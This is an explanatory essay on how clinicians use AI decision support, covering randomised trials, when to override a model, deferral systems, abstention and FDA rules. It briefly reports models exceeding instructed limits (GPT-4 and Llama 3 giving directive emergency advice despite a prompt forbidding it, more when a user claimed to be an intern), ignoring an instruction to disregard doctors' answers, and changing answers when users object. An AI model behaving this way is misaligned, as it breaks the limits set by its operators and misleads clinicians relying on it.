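Earlier evidence suggested that doctors defer more when they see the model's answer before forming their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order affects the quality of doctors' answers. Seventy American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the model's analysis first and 43 to write down their own answers first. The software could then set out where doctor and model agreed and disagreed.

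| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between doctors who saw the model's analysis first and those who saw it later was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

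This seems to contradict the suggestion that doctors should commit to an answer before they see the advice. As with persuasive explanations, doctors may have scored higher because they deferred more to a model that was usually right. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice. The same deference could have lowered the scores if the advice had been wrong half the time, as it was in Qazi's trials.

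Both kinds of mistake could still occur in this trial. When doctors answered first and then consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in most of the others.

Letting the doctor go first also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the model did. This happened even though the prompt told the model to ignore the doctor's answers. A doctor who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get back much of their own opinion and take the agreement as confirmation.

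Doctors sometimes caught the model's mistakes. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature, 99.6°F (37.6°C), was below the usual threshold. The model immediately accepted the correction.

### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health's AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already typed into the record, so the clinician goes first. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool at Penda's 16 clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it.

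Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events without knowing who had used the tool.

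Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. Comparing the odds in the two groups gives

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

An odds ratio above 1 means failure was more common with the tool. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers got an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests failure was less common with the tool, although the interval includes 1.

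This can happen when clinics have different failure rates and the two groups' patients are spread unevenly between them. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) |

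The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to Clinic A, where failures are common. Clinic A may have sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients at the same clinic.

The patient numbers in the example are close to those at two of Penda's clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but this imbalance probably explains at least part of it. The clinical officers may also have differed, and the adjustment allows for that too. In a separate analysis, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain.

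The adjusted ratio is the better guide, but it doesn't establish that the tool prevented treatment failures. The estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

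The officers' records did improve. In the expert panel's review of 2,000 visits, the adjusted odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Diagnoses and notes improved by similar margins.

Better plans did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures, possibly because about 98% of patients in both groups had none, which left little room for improvement. The panel was also rating what the officers had written, and the software let them copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the paperwork and not in the care. For example, there was no significant difference in how often feverish patients received the correct antibiotic treatment. However, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents.

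An earlier study by Korom and colleagues (2025), which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, covered 39,849 visits at 15 of the same clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visit records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

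That study ended four days before the randomised trial began, so some officers in the trial's control group may have used AI Consult a few weeks earlier. Anything they learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups. The 2025 study provides some evidence of such learning, as the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool.

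### What clinicians did with red alerts

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which clinicians had to acknowledge but could then ignore. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

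The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision about following the advice was justified, and concluded that 71.6% of these decisions were not. That figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that clinicians followed the tool blindly. The counts that Agweyu and colleagues give in a flow diagram show nearly the opposite:

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
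| Justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, and in 701 of them clinicians had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

The panel may have been too strict. It rejected 85% of the decisions to follow only part of the advice, although it may be sensible to take the most important step and skip a minor one. The patient may also have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and the clinician may not have recorded this. But even if every partial response was reasonable, that leaves 232 serious alerts that clinicians ignored completely, and the panel agreed with them in only 18 of those cases.

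Penda had seen the same problem in 2025. Korom and colleagues found that at first 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, which suggests that many were not acting on them. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

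The reduction in treatment errors followed a similar pattern, rising from 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 12.7% once the coaching was under way. The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, because it was meant to show what happens in routine care.

### Why the laboratory and the clinic disagree

The experiments show that doctors often accept wrong advice, even after training, and the Kenyan trial shows that clinicians can also leave much sound advice unused. These results are compatible because the settings differ in how often the advice is wrong and how much work it takes to follow.

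In an experiment, a doctor can accept a suggestion by writing down a different diagnosis, but a clinical officer who accepts a red alert may have to repeat an examination, order a test or tell a patient that the plan has changed, while other people wait. The alert is also a criticism of something the officer has already written, whereas doctors in most of the laboratory studies could consult the advice while they were still deciding.

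The researchers in Kenya examined only red alerts, so they did not measure how often a green tick falsely reassured a clinician. False reassurance may be common. In the 2025 study, independent physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green. In some of these visits, the clinician could not see the tick, so it didn't necessarily cause the errors, but AI Consult had not flagged them. The physicians also often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error.

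In another trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians who did and didn't have help from a chatbot called PreA, looking for signs of copying. A computer program did barely better than chance at telling the notes apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored good suggestions.

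The largest difference is probably in how often the advice was wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations, whereas the Kenyan panel rated only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. These are the clinicians' responses to the safe and unsafe advice, leaving out the 40 alerts that the panel rated neutral:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
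|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Unsafe (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians had some ability to tell unsafe advice from safe advice. They completely rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. But they followed at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases (60%). They rejected safe advice more often in total (206 times) only because there was much more of it.

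If half of the 1,000 alerts had been unsafe and clinicians had responded at the same rates, they would have followed unsafe advice at least in part about 298 times and completely rejected safe advice about 112 times. These results would have been much closer to those of the laboratory experiments, but they depend on counting partial responses as following the advice. If only full compliance counts, clinicians would have followed unsafe advice about 107 times and failed to fully follow safe advice about 402 times. The estimates for unsafe advice are also rough because they come from only 42 alerts.

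## When should a clinician override the model?

A clinician should override a model when her evidence against its advice outweighs its better record. How much evidence she needs depends on how accurate she and the model are, and on whether wrongly overriding it or wrongly following it would do more harm.

### A worked disagreement

Suppose a clinician has to choose between two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home. The model makes the right choice for 90% of patients and the clinician for 80%. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the patients she gets wrong. Out of 100 patients:

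| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 |

The clinician and the model disagree about 26 patients, and the model is right about 18 of them. A clinician who always follows the model gets 90 patients right. If she overrides it every time they disagree, she gets 80 right, the same as without it. If she could always tell which of the two was right, she would get 98.

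Following is therefore the better default, but good overriding could prevent most of the remaining errors. When she knows only that they disagree, the odds are 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1, that the model is right. The strength of any further evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if she is right, divided by how probable it is if the model is right:

odds that the clinician is right = (8 / 18) × likelihood ratio

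The odds favour her once the likelihood ratio is above 2.25.

Suppose she checks the chart whenever they disagree. She finds a fact that counts against the model's advice in half of the cases where she is right and a tenth of those where the model is right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If she overrides only when she finds such a fact, she corrects 4 of the model's 8 errors and overturns 1.8 of its 18 correct answers, so her accuracy rises to 92.2%. If she instead overrides whenever she feels uneasy, and she feels uneasy in 60% of the cases where she is right and 40% of those where the model is right, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and her accuracy falls to 87.6%.

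The evidence also has to be new. The evidence behind her first answer is already part of her 80%, so she can't count it again unless it is much stronger than usual.

If the model and the clinician make independent errors, the bar for overriding is the model's odds of being right divided by the clinician's. For a model that is right 90% of the time and a clinician who is right 80% of the time, that is (90/10) / (80/20) = 2.25. For a kidney specialist who is right in about 95% of kidney cases, the bar is 9/19, or 0.47, which is below 1, so her own answer should be the default. For a doctor who is right only 60% of the time outside her specialty, the bar is 6. A doctor may therefore have good reason to override the same model often in one field and rarely in another.

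### Which mistake would be worse

So far, the calculation has treated both mistakes as equally harmful. If they aren't, the clinician should override when

likelihood ratio > 2.25 × (harm of wrongly overriding / harm of wrongly following)

If wrongly following the model does three times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, the bar falls to a likelihood ratio of 0.75. With no further evidence the ratio is 1, which is above that bar, so overriding becomes the default. In the 26 disagreements, always following the model would do 8 × 3 = 24 units of harm, and always overriding it would do 18.

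But the bar for overriding depends on whether the model or the clinician recommends admission. Suppose a missed emergency is three times as bad as a needless admission. The bar is 0.75 when the clinician would admit the patient and the model would not, because wrongly following the model means missing an emergency. It rises to 6.75 when the model would admit and the clinician would not, because wrongly overriding the model then means missing an emergency. In both cases, the patient should be admitted unless there is good evidence against it.

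These figures also assume that half of all patients need admission. Suppose only 10% do, and the model and the clinician are each as accurate with patients who need admission as with those who don't. When only the clinician wants to admit, the model is right about 20 times as often as she is, because most such disagreements are her false alarms. A harm ratio of three would no longer justify overriding by default, but a ratio of 50, the invented figure in the earlier comparison of two models, still would. This is the same reasoning as the treatment threshold, with the disagreement treated as further evidence about the patient.

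### When they make the same mistakes

The model's and the clinician's errors are seldom independent, because some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. Suppose that out of 100 patients, the clinician is wrong for 20, the model is wrong for 10, and both are wrong for c. Then only the model is right for 20 − c patients, and only the clinician is right for 10 − c. If their errors are equally harmful, the bar for overriding the model is (20 − c) / (10 − c).

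| Both wrong | Disagreements | Bar for overriding | Accuracy with perfect selection | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 26% | 2.25 | 98% | 97% |
| 6% | 18% | 3.5 | 94% | 93% |
| 9% | 12% | 11 | 91% | 90% |

As the clinician's and the model's errors overlap more, the clinician has less to gain from overriding the model and needs better evidence to do so. Agreement between them also becomes less reassuring.

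The way clinics use these tools can increase the overlap between clinicians' errors and the model's. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes, so if she leaves out a symptom, the model can't consider it either. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4's list was much more likely to include all of a doctor's diagnoses if the doctor had entered them first. A hospital can estimate the overlap by having clinicians and the model answer the same past cases separately, then counting how often both were wrong.

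### The broken leg

The question of when experts should overrule a calculation is older than language models. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study.

Meehl also described an exception, in which a formula reliably predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, and the observer should ignore its prediction. In terms of the calculation above, the broken leg has such a large likelihood ratio that the formula's record hardly matters.

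In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that such exceptions exist, but concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many of them and introduced more errors than they corrected. The clinician who acts on her unease does the same, correcting 4.8 errors and introducing 7.2.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of experts and formulas and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only eight studies, and in most of those they had more information than the formula. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favoring experts at no more than 5%. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which suggests that extra information often made their judgments worse.

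It is unclear whether these results apply to a language model that reads free text, because broken legs (facts that justify an override) can be harder to recognise with one. A formula has a short list of inputs, so a clinician can see that a broken leg isn't among them. A language model may have read about the broken leg in the notes, and the clinician has to find out whether it did. Even then, the model may not have used the information. GPT-5.4, for example, prescribed a form of heparin to a patient with a recorded heparin allergy.

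The formulas also had two advantages that language models often lack. A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, while a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next or change with an irrelevant detail. Researchers had usually tested each formula on the outcome it predicted, but clinicians can ask a language model almost anything, including questions on which it hasn't been tested.

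The warning about finding too many exceptions probably applies to language models too, because it concerns people rather than formulas. In Kenya, clinicians who received red alerts completely rejected far more safe advice than unsafe advice, which is consistent with the warning. But the warning applies only where the model is more accurate than the clinician, and a hospital would have to establish that for each kind of question.

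### Strong reasons and weak ones

The best reason to override the model is a decisive fact that it didn't have. For the woman with the bladder infection, the old letter recording a severe reaction to cefalexin is decisive. The clinician should first check whether the model had the letter, but she should override a recommendation for cefalexin even if it did.

A false premise in the rationale can be almost as strong a reason to override, if the recommendation no longer holds once the premise is corrected. Suppose a model recommends a full dose of a drug on the grounds that the patient's kidneys are healthy, but yesterday's blood test shows they are failing. The blood result is a reason to change the dose whether or not the model's stated reason was its real one.

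A patient may also be unlike those in the model's tests, in which case the model's 90% accuracy may not apply, though its advice may still be right. If the model's accuracy falls to 70% for such patients and the clinician's stays at 80%, the bar falls from 2.25 to 0.58. But the clinician may also do worse with unusual patients, and if her accuracy falls to 60%, the bar is 1.56.

A patient's refusal is a different kind of reason to override the model, because a competent adult can refuse even the best treatment. The refusal isn't evidence that the model has made a medical mistake, so no likelihood ratio applies. Even when patients don't refuse, their priorities change how much each harm matters. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and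 a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would prefer to monitor the patient without treatment. Guidelines don't settle the matter, because small clots may not always need treatment when the risk of bleeding is high.

The system in this example already adjusts its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, so the doctor shouldn't count the history of bleeding again. But the patient is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. The doctor has this information, which the system lacks, and it makes the risk of bleeding matter more in the decision.

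Irreversible harm matters because it changes the harm ratio. If the model recommends surgery and the clinician would rather wait, she needs less evidence to override it, because she can usually operate later if waiting turns out to be wrong, but she can't undo an operation. In other cases, waiting causes the irreversible harm. According to Pozzi and colleagues, as many as 30% of patients with an untreated acute clot in the lung die, so a clinician would need very good evidence to override advice to treat a patient with a large clot.

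Unfamiliarity with a recommendation is a weak reason to override it. A doctor who asks about something outside her specialty will often get correct advice that she hasn't seen before. She should look it up, but she is about as likely to be surprised when the model is right as when it is wrong.

An unpersuasive style is even weaker, since the medical students in Wuhan found GPT-4o's explanations about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

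The value of a trained clinician's instinct is harder to judge. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people who favour deferring to AI undervalue this knowledge, which takes years to acquire and is hard to put into words. They may be right, but instinct can be tested like any other evidence. A clinician could record how strongly she feels each time she disagrees with the model, then compare her notes with the patients' outcomes.

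### What a mistake in the rationale shows

A rationale often doesn't reflect what produced the answer, so an error in it may be weak evidence of whether the recommendation is right. The error counts against the recommendation only to the extent that such errors are more common when the recommendation is wrong. If 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones had an error in the rationale, an error would have a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to justify overriding in the worked example. If the figures were 30% and 20%, the ratio would be 1.5, which isn't enough. In Spitzer's study of radiologists, GPT-4's explanation was incorrect every time its step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, but it was also incorrect in some cases where the diagnosis was right.

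A clinician who finds a factual error should check whether the treatment is still right given the corrected fact. If that fact rules out the treatment, she has a strong reason to override. If it only removes the model's stated reason, the treatment may still be right for another reason. In the Mainz case, the model's stated reason for radiotherapy was the resection status, but the tumour's stage already required radiotherapy, so overriding the recommendation because of its bad rationale would have harmed the patient.

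She can also correct the fact and ask again, preferably in a new conversation. Models often change their answers when a user objects, so if she argues in the same conversation, a new answer might not be due to the corrected fact. If the recommendation stays the same, the error probably didn't produce it. The recommendation could still be wrong, since the model may have ignored the corrected fact too.

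### Checking, testing, asking and waiting

When a clinician disagrees with the model, they can often check the one fact that would settle the disagreement before deciding whether to override. Looking up an allergy or repeating a temperature reading takes a minute or two, and the result can have a very large likelihood ratio.

A test is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. In the worked example, suppose a test has a 90% chance of correctly identifying whether the model or the clinician is right. If the clinician orders it for all 26 disagreements and follows the results, she will be right in 23.4 of them, compared with 18 if she follows the model. Her overall accuracy rises from 90% to 95.4%. She gains about one correct decision for every five tests, so if wrong decisions are equally harmful either way, the test is worth ordering when a wrong decision does more than about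 five times as much harm as the test. A test that is right only 65% of the time would be useless here, because its likelihood ratio of 1.9 is too low for any result to justify overriding the model.

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a general rule for diagnosis: if an AI system contradicts the doctor in charge, another doctor should give a second opinion. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI system can't.

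If the colleague is also right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the model's and the clinician's, her support has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the clinician should override. This raises accuracy to 92.8%, though the model is still right in 36% of the cases where both doctors disagree with it. If the two doctors trained together and tend to make the same mistakes, the colleague's support is weaker evidence.

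Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time the patient may not have, and that the second doctor may suggest a third treatment. For the clot in the lung, she might recommend a drug that dissolves clots. These are good reasons not to require a second opinion for every disagreement, but they don't count against asking for one when a colleague is available and the patient is stable.

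Some disagreements have a middle option. In the same example, the doctor could give a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. But a compromise isn't automatically safer, because when the patient needs the full treatment, partial treatment may cause side effects without curing the disease.

Delay is most useful when the patient's condition will soon show whether the doctor or the model was right, and someone is watching for changes. A doctor who chooses to monitor the patient with the clot should decide in advance which changes would lead her to start treatment.

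### Is the model a peer?

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. One common view in philosophy is that when they disagree, both should become less confident. Grote and Berens (2020) apply this problem to medicine in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*. In an example that Pozzi and colleagues discuss, a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree, with about equal confidence, about whether a patient has skin cancer. Grote and Berens think it is hard to know how much weight to give the algorithm when nobody can see how it reaches its results. But they suggest that deferring to it would be reasonable, since it probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

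The worked example offers only limited support for this. If the clinician and the model are equally accurate and their errors do equal harm, the bar is 1, and any further evidence in the clinician's favour justifies overriding. Learning from several experts might make the model more accurate than any one of them, but it may also have picked up mistakes that they and the clinician all make, so its test results are better evidence of its accuracy than the number of experts it learned from.

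Bjerring and Busch took a stronger position in 2021, arguing that a doctor who wants to hold the best-supported belief should accept the verdict of a superior AI system, although they worried this would conflict with patient-centred medicine. Her unspoken expertise might sometimes excuse her for not following the system's advice, but she would have to justify doing so.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that good performance doesn't make a system an authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of epistemic authority, on which an authority's word is a reason both to believe what it says and to disregard other relevant evidence. They argue that a model's advice shouldn't have that status, because the doctor and the system often know different things about the patient, and the doctor has to answer for the decision. The calculation supports this reply, since ignoring all other evidence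 would make sense only if the clinician were never right when she disagreed with the model.

They are equally critical of guidelines that tell clinicians to overrule AI "when necessary" without saying when that is. Needless overruling can also cause harm. Their example, which they see as typical, is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which someone overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They also note that few cases involving medical AI have been documented.

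They propose that clinicians consider what kind of disagreement they have with the model, and accept that both sides may be wrong or partly right. This is sensible, especially when there are more than two treatments to choose from. But they leave more explicit criteria to future research, so their proposal gives a doctor treating a patient little more guidance than the guidelines they criticise.

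### Systems that hand the case over

Software can also make part of this decision by answering some cases and passing others to a person. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which decides whether to use the prediction or pass the case to the expert. The rejector learns from examples of the expert's past decisions, so it can account for which cases the expert handles well.

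*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the cost of passing on a case as the expert's error plus a fixed charge for her time. If m is the probability that the model is right about this case and h the probability that the expert is, the system should hand the case over when

1 − m > α(1 − h) + β

where α is the weight given to the expert's mistakes and β is the charge. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right, α is 1 and β is 0.05. If the expert is right about 80% of such cases, the system should hand the case over, because 0.30 is more than 0.25. If she is right about only 72%, it should keep the case, because 0.30 is less than 0.33. A model's uncertainty is therefore not enough reason to hand over a case that the expert would find just as hard.

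Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, learned when to rely on an existing AI system's reading of a medical image and when to rely on a clinician's, by comparing the system's confidence scores with the past record of both. On past British breast-screening data, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But CoDoC had a single task, a clear right answer and a numerical score for every image, and a language model that answers free-text questions usually has none of these.

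Researchers have begun to adapt the approach to language models. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) combines the prescriptions that a model produces under several versions of a learned prompt, and hands the case to a clinician when those prescriptions vary too much. This should catch cases where the model has no clear choice of drug, but it won't catch mistakes that the model makes under every version of the prompt. *DoC* (2026) trains a model to follow a clinician's conversation with a patient and repeatedly decide whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait for more information.

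Models often respond differently to the same evidence about a patient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models, from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, on 50 synthetic patients, revealing a quarter of the evidence, then half, three quarters and all of it. At each stage, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen asked for more information about half of them, although there was none left.

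Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen requested with facts picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after a requested fact and 57% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The requested facts didn't reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. Sensible questions may therefore make a model look more careful without making it more accurate.

### Models that admit they don't know

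A simpler safeguard is for a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on two sets of medical exam questions, using four versions of each question: as written, with an option to abstain, with key facts removed, and with both changes. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain, and larger models and better prompts made little difference.

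The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The method uses a sample of questions with known answers to find a probability cut-off that would include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Suppose the cut-off is 20%. If a model gives four drugs probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first two. A larger set means more uncertainty. The 90% is an average over similar questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the set is right 90% of the time for a particular kind of patient.

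Adding the option to abstain increased most models' uncertainty much more than removing essential facts did. Machcha and colleagues take this as a reason to give models an explicit way to abstain. That is easy and worth doing, but the result is also worrying, because missing facts ought to affect uncertainty more than the list of options does. Some of the increase may be an artefact, since an extra option can spread the probability across more answers.

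*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from this study and another that medical models' accuracy is almost unrelated to how often they abstain. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model with the best exam score will also be the best at abstaining when it can't answer reliably.

Newer general-purpose models also differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in six fields, including health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partly or not at all, out of all those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

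A model with a 59% rate doesn't get 59% of its answers wrong, because the rate leaves out everything it answered correctly. The published scores can be converted into a more useful figure, the share of a model's answers that were right when it gave one. These are approximate and ignore partial answers:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
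| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, but an answer from Gemini 4 Argon was more likely to be right because Argon declined to answer about half of them. Clinicians who can easily look things up might therefore prefer Argon, though Fable might be more useful to those with nobody to ask. Recalling facts is only a small part of choosing a treatment, so these figures can't replace the 90% in the worked example.

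Clinicians may not make much use of stated uncertainty. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 clinicians working through complex cases. The clinicians mostly used language models to look something up or confirm a single point, and they disliked advice given as probabilities. They engaged more critically when asked to write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt.

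## What must a clinician be able to check under current rules?

A clinician can override a model for a good reason only if she can check its advice. American and European law both address this, mainly by placing duties on software makers. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. From August 2028, the European Union will require most medical AI to be open to human checking.

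### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a guideline.
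3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

A language model that reads typed notes can easily meet the first two criteria. Software that advises patients fails the third. The fourth concerns what the company intends the software to make possible, so a doctor who never looks at the basis for a recommendation does not break this law.

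*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and companies may meet the criteria in ways it doesn't describe.

Software that gives one specific instruction instead of a set of options fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The policy is hard to apply to a language model because the model may name a single drug whether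 or not there are other good choices. For example, it may recommend only cefalexin to two women with bladder infections, even if cefalexin is the only suitable drug for one and the other has three good choices.

The FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. It now treats such software as failing the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach is the same, and that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm about sepsis or a stroke is a device, so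 a red alert like AI Consult's would probably count as one in an American clinic if it warned of sepsis.

The time-critical rule makes sense, because if nobody at the bedside has time to check the advice, somebody should test the software beforehand. But MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. A doctor who consults a language model in an emergency is therefore using a tool the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

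### When models ignored the limits

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether an instruction could keep a general-purpose model within the exemption. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support a health professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in time-critical cases. They then asked about preventive care and five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Each model answered each request five times.

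All the final answers about preventive care complied. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its answers and Llama 3 in 52%. When the user then claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do, the rates were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

Weissman and colleagues' judgment that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate is doubtful, because their examples include Llama 3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis, opioid overdose and stroke. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

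Both models are now obsolete, and 25 emergency answers from each is a small sample, so the percentages are of historical interest. The study also shows that following instructions can conflict with good care, since a model that left adrenaline out of its answer on anaphylaxis would have followed its instructions. The FDA still authorises a device for a stated use, while people can ask a language model about anything, which is the mismatch Weissman and colleagues identified.

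### Does a written rationale show the basis?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- which information it needs, and of what quality
- how the developers built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- which facts about this patient are relevant, and which are missing or unexpected

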